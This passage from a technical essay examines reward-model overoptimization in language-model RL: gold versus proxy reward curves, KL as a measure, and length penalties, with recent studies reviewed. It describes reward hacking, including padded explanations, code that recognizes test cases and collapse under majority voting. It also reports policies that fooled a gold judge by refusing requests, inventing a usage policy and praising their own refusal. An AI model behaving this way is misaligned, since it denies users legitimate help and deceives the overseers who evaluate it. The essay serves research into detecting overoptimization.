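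How far gold reward falls also depends on how good the proxy is. Mahmoud and colleagues ran the same training with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the model's score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, it was still rising at the last checkpoint. A strong judge might only postpone the peak. The one in this experiment did credit some criteria that a panel of three better judges unanimously rejected, but their share of newly credited criteria held steady at 15% to 28%. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

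### Gold reward in recent training runs

Nobody seems to have published a curve of gold reward against KL for a model that writes long chains of thought. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) comes closest, plotting gold reward against training iterations for reinforcement learning on DeepScaleR, a set of mathematics problems. In one run, a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model judged whether answers were correct. GPT-4o provided the gold reward by scoring responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

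The two rewards stayed close for about 450 iterations. The training reward then diverged from GPT-4o's reward, which dropped steeply towards the end of the run. Accuracy on separate evaluations also fell, and training collapsed. The small judge had done well in static tests before the run. In runs with other verifiers, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's throughout, so training a model to reason about mathematics was not enough to cause the fall.

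Other evidence comes from rewards that models generate for themselves, such as majority voting. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these rewards and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. The timing of the collapse depended mainly on the starting model. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions under majority voting, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output. Qwen models specialized in mathematics improved under the same reward.

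*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) comes closest to isolating the cause. It compares training on correct labels, on majority-vote labels, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked. When the model was trained on all the majority-vote labels, its performance improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Masking the wrong labels stabilized it. This suggests that errors in the proxy caused the deterioration, rather than distance from the reference policy. However, masking also removes some training signal, so it may have lowered the KL as well.

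The number of training problems can also matter. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites a finding that training on majority votes was stable with 128 problems or fewer, but consistently led to reward hacking with 512 or more. It attributes this to the fact that a general bias, such as a preferred answer, earns reward on every problem at once, whereas learning to solve one problem earns reward only on that problem. This explanation doesn't involve output length or KL.

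Falling gold reward and very long outputs appear together in one set of experiments. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters against rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both scored responses to separate test questions. For the 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

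By then, every science response was running to the length limit, and most of the text was repeated headers and placeholder lists. This is what the worrying argument would predict. But such template text has low entropy, so it may have added little KL per token, and Yang and colleagues don't report KL. They also made the proxy less predictable by randomly leaving out about half of each rubric's criteria at every training step. This evidently helped, but the fall on science questions was still 16.4 points, down from 21.5.

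Gold reward can also fall without longer outputs. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program allows or blocks a request. Because they could run the program on all 124,416 possible inputs, they could compute exactly which features of a request determined each decision. One proxy checked only whether the features cited in an explanation were sufficient to determine the decision, so it did not penalize citing irrelevant ones.

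After 150 steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, but the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to an average of 0.871. The model had learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The explanations started at around 60 words and did not become unusually long, so overoptimization does not require a large increase in length.

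### Reading the curve at an inflated KL

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted R = d · (α − β · log d), where d is the square root of the KL and β is a fitted coefficient, not the strength of a KL penalty. The slope is α − β − β · log d, so gold reward peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1),

where the gain is β · d. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.3, d is 10.3 at the peak, which is a KL of about 106 nats, and the gain is 3.1.

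Suppose a team fits this curve to runs with 500-token outputs, then trains a model that writes 20,000 tokens and measures a KL of 400 nats. At 400 nats, the curve predicts that the gain has fallen to 2.0, so training should have stopped much earlier. But perhaps only 60 of those nats are comparable to the KL in the fitted runs, and the rest come from small differences in wording across the extra tokens. If so, the curve predicts a gain of 3.0 that is still rising, and stopping early would be a mistake.

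| KL used to read the curve | Predicted gain | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nats (400 scaled down by length) | 2.07 | rising |
| 60 nats (the part that counts) | 2.99 | rising |
| 106 nats | 3.09 | peak |
| 400 nats (the measured total) | 2.03 | falling |

The 2022 runs surely contained some reward-neutral KL too. This doesn't matter if its share stays the same. Suppose a fraction s of the KL affects the reward, and the gold reward follows the same kind of curve in that part alone, with coefficients a and b. Substituting √s · d for d gives

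R = d · (α − β · log d), with α = √s · (a − b · log √s) and β = √s · b.

The fitted coefficients therefore absorb s, and the curve holds for any run with the same s. If half the KL in the short runs affected the reward, then 30 nats out of 60 did. A long run with 400 nats, of which only 30 (7.5%) affect the reward, corresponds to 60 nats on the old curve. If half of the long run's KL still affects the reward, the curve should be read at 400 nats and the warning is correct. The previous sections suggest that the share could easily fall as outputs get longer, but nobody has measured it.

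Even with the right KL, the predicted peak is very sensitive to the fit. Lowering β from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 nats to 403, and raising it to 0.35 moves it to 41. The choice of formula matters just as much. A quadratic in d with its peak at the same point would predict a gain of 0.4 at 400 nats, rather than 2.0. Gao and colleagues advise caution in extrapolating, because more capable policies might learn to manipulate the proxy in ways that break the trend.

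### New plans in ordinary prose

Dividing by length can cause the opposite mistake. If the team scales its 400 nats down by the ratio of the two lengths, it gets 10 nats. The curve gives almost the same gain at 10 nats as at 400, but 10 is well before the peak, so the team would conclude that it should keep training. If most of the 400 nats did affect the reward, however, gold reward would already be falling.

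Averaging KL divergence over tokens is particularly misleading when a few decisions matter much more than the rest of the text. Suppose that in one out of a thousand responses to a programming task, the reference policy writes code that recognizes the test cases instead of solving the problem. If passing the tests is the proxy reward, the trained policy could learn to do this every time with a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Over 20,000 tokens, that is 0.00035 nats per token. A slight change of style that adds 0.01 nats per token adds 200 nats over the same length and may do no harm.

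This is the basis for an argument that KL penalties constrain a model's wording more than its plans. A penalty prevents gibberish, but a model can still write fluent paragraphs that lead up to exploiting the reward. The argument holds for plans that the reference policy sometimes adopts, but a penalty does constrain plans that the reference policy almost never adopts. KL compares whole responses, so always adopting such a plan produces a large KL divergence, even if every sentence reads naturally.

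*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of a new plan. The study repeated the 2022 design with newer models, using GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge and training smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward fell, as in 2022. When the smaller judges reasoned before scoring, the policies earned high gold rewards as well.

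However, the policies did this by deceiving the gold judge. They refused the user's request, invented a usage policy that prohibited it, and added an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The responses had at most 2,048 tokens, and Liu and colleagues trained the policies without a KL penalty by default. A curve of gold reward against KL would have shown only success, because the gold reward was wrong.

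Even if most of a run's KL is reward-neutral, that is only partly reassuring, because some plans take little KL to adopt. If 95% of a run's 400 nats comes from harmless changes in wording, the other 20 nats are still enough for the policy to always adopt a plan that the reference policy would choose once in 485 million responses.

### Penalizing length

If overoptimization came mainly from length, penalizing longer responses should prevent it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO and two related methods, using seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rates stood in for gold reward.

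In most configurations, the win rate rose with KL and then fell. Models with loose KL constraints often did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse as KL kept growing. Adding Park and colleagues' length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model changed the relationship between KL and win rate, but the win rate still peaked and declined. Rafailov and colleagues say that the penalty "might even exacerbate" overoptimization. At low KL, the penalized model did worse than the unpenalized one.

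A response's length predicted its log-ratio between the trained and reference policies better for smaller models and for models with tighter KL constraints. The part of a policy's change that correlates with length can therefore vary even within one training method, which is a reason to doubt that the reward-neutral share stays constant.

The 2022 formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so we can't use the data to choose between the two formulas, which give very different predictions at high KL. These are 2024 results for short summaries, and none of the models learned to reason at length.

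### Alternatives to KL on the horizontal axis

Proxy reward is the most obvious alternative to KL because training optimizes it, and it has no built-in dependence on length. In 2022, reinforcement learning and best-of-n also looked more alike when compared by proxy reward than by KL, although reinforcement learning needed a larger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's early gains and then peaked at a higher gold reward.

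Proxy reward stops being informative once it saturates. When Arunkumar and colleagues rewarded only the correct allow-or-block decision, the proxy reached its maximum almost immediately, and 137 of 150 steps gave no learning signal. Two runs can also have similar proxy rewards but different gold rewards. Late in Yang and colleagues' science runs, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter model averaged 94.8% on the training reward and 50.4% on the gold score, while the version trained with about 30% of the criteria left out averaged 96.3% and 56.8%.

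Another option is answer KL, which compares only the distributions of final answers. It suits mathematics, and it would show a majority-vote policy collapsing onto one answer. But it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and it would miss padded explanations, where the decision stays the same and only the reasons get worse. For essays, where every response is effectively a different answer, answer KL equals sequence KL.

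Most of the recent curves are plotted against training steps, which are easy to record but hard to compare between runs, because how much a step changes the policy depends on the learning rate, the batch size and the model. In the 2022 experiments, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than the 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps, but both reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL, which a plot against steps would have hidden.

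Without a KL penalty, KL in those experiments grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. This made d roughly proportional to steps, so the gold reward curve would have had the same shape plotted against either. This pattern may not hold if outputs get much longer partway through a run, and the peak's position relative to the rest of the curve could then be quite different on the two axes. Steps are still useful for comparing models trained with the same recipe. He et al. propose counting the steps before collapse under a self-generated reward as a quick test of how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning with correct labels.

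Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a different measure, which needs neither the original model nor a gold judge. They show the current policy the rubric, sample ten responses to each of 300 prompts, and calculate how much less likely each response would be if the policy had not seen the rubric. The measure is the average log-ratio per token between the policy with the rubric and without it. This gap should close as the policy learns to follow the rubric without being shown it.

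In all four of their main runs, this gap moved closely with the reference judges' reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of that reward's peak. The training judge's reward kept rising until the end or nearly so, which made it useless for deciding when to stop. But the gap is an average over tokens, so a rare change of plan could barely affect it, and it requires a rubric for each prompt. It has also had only limited testing, on a model that doesn't write long chains of thought.
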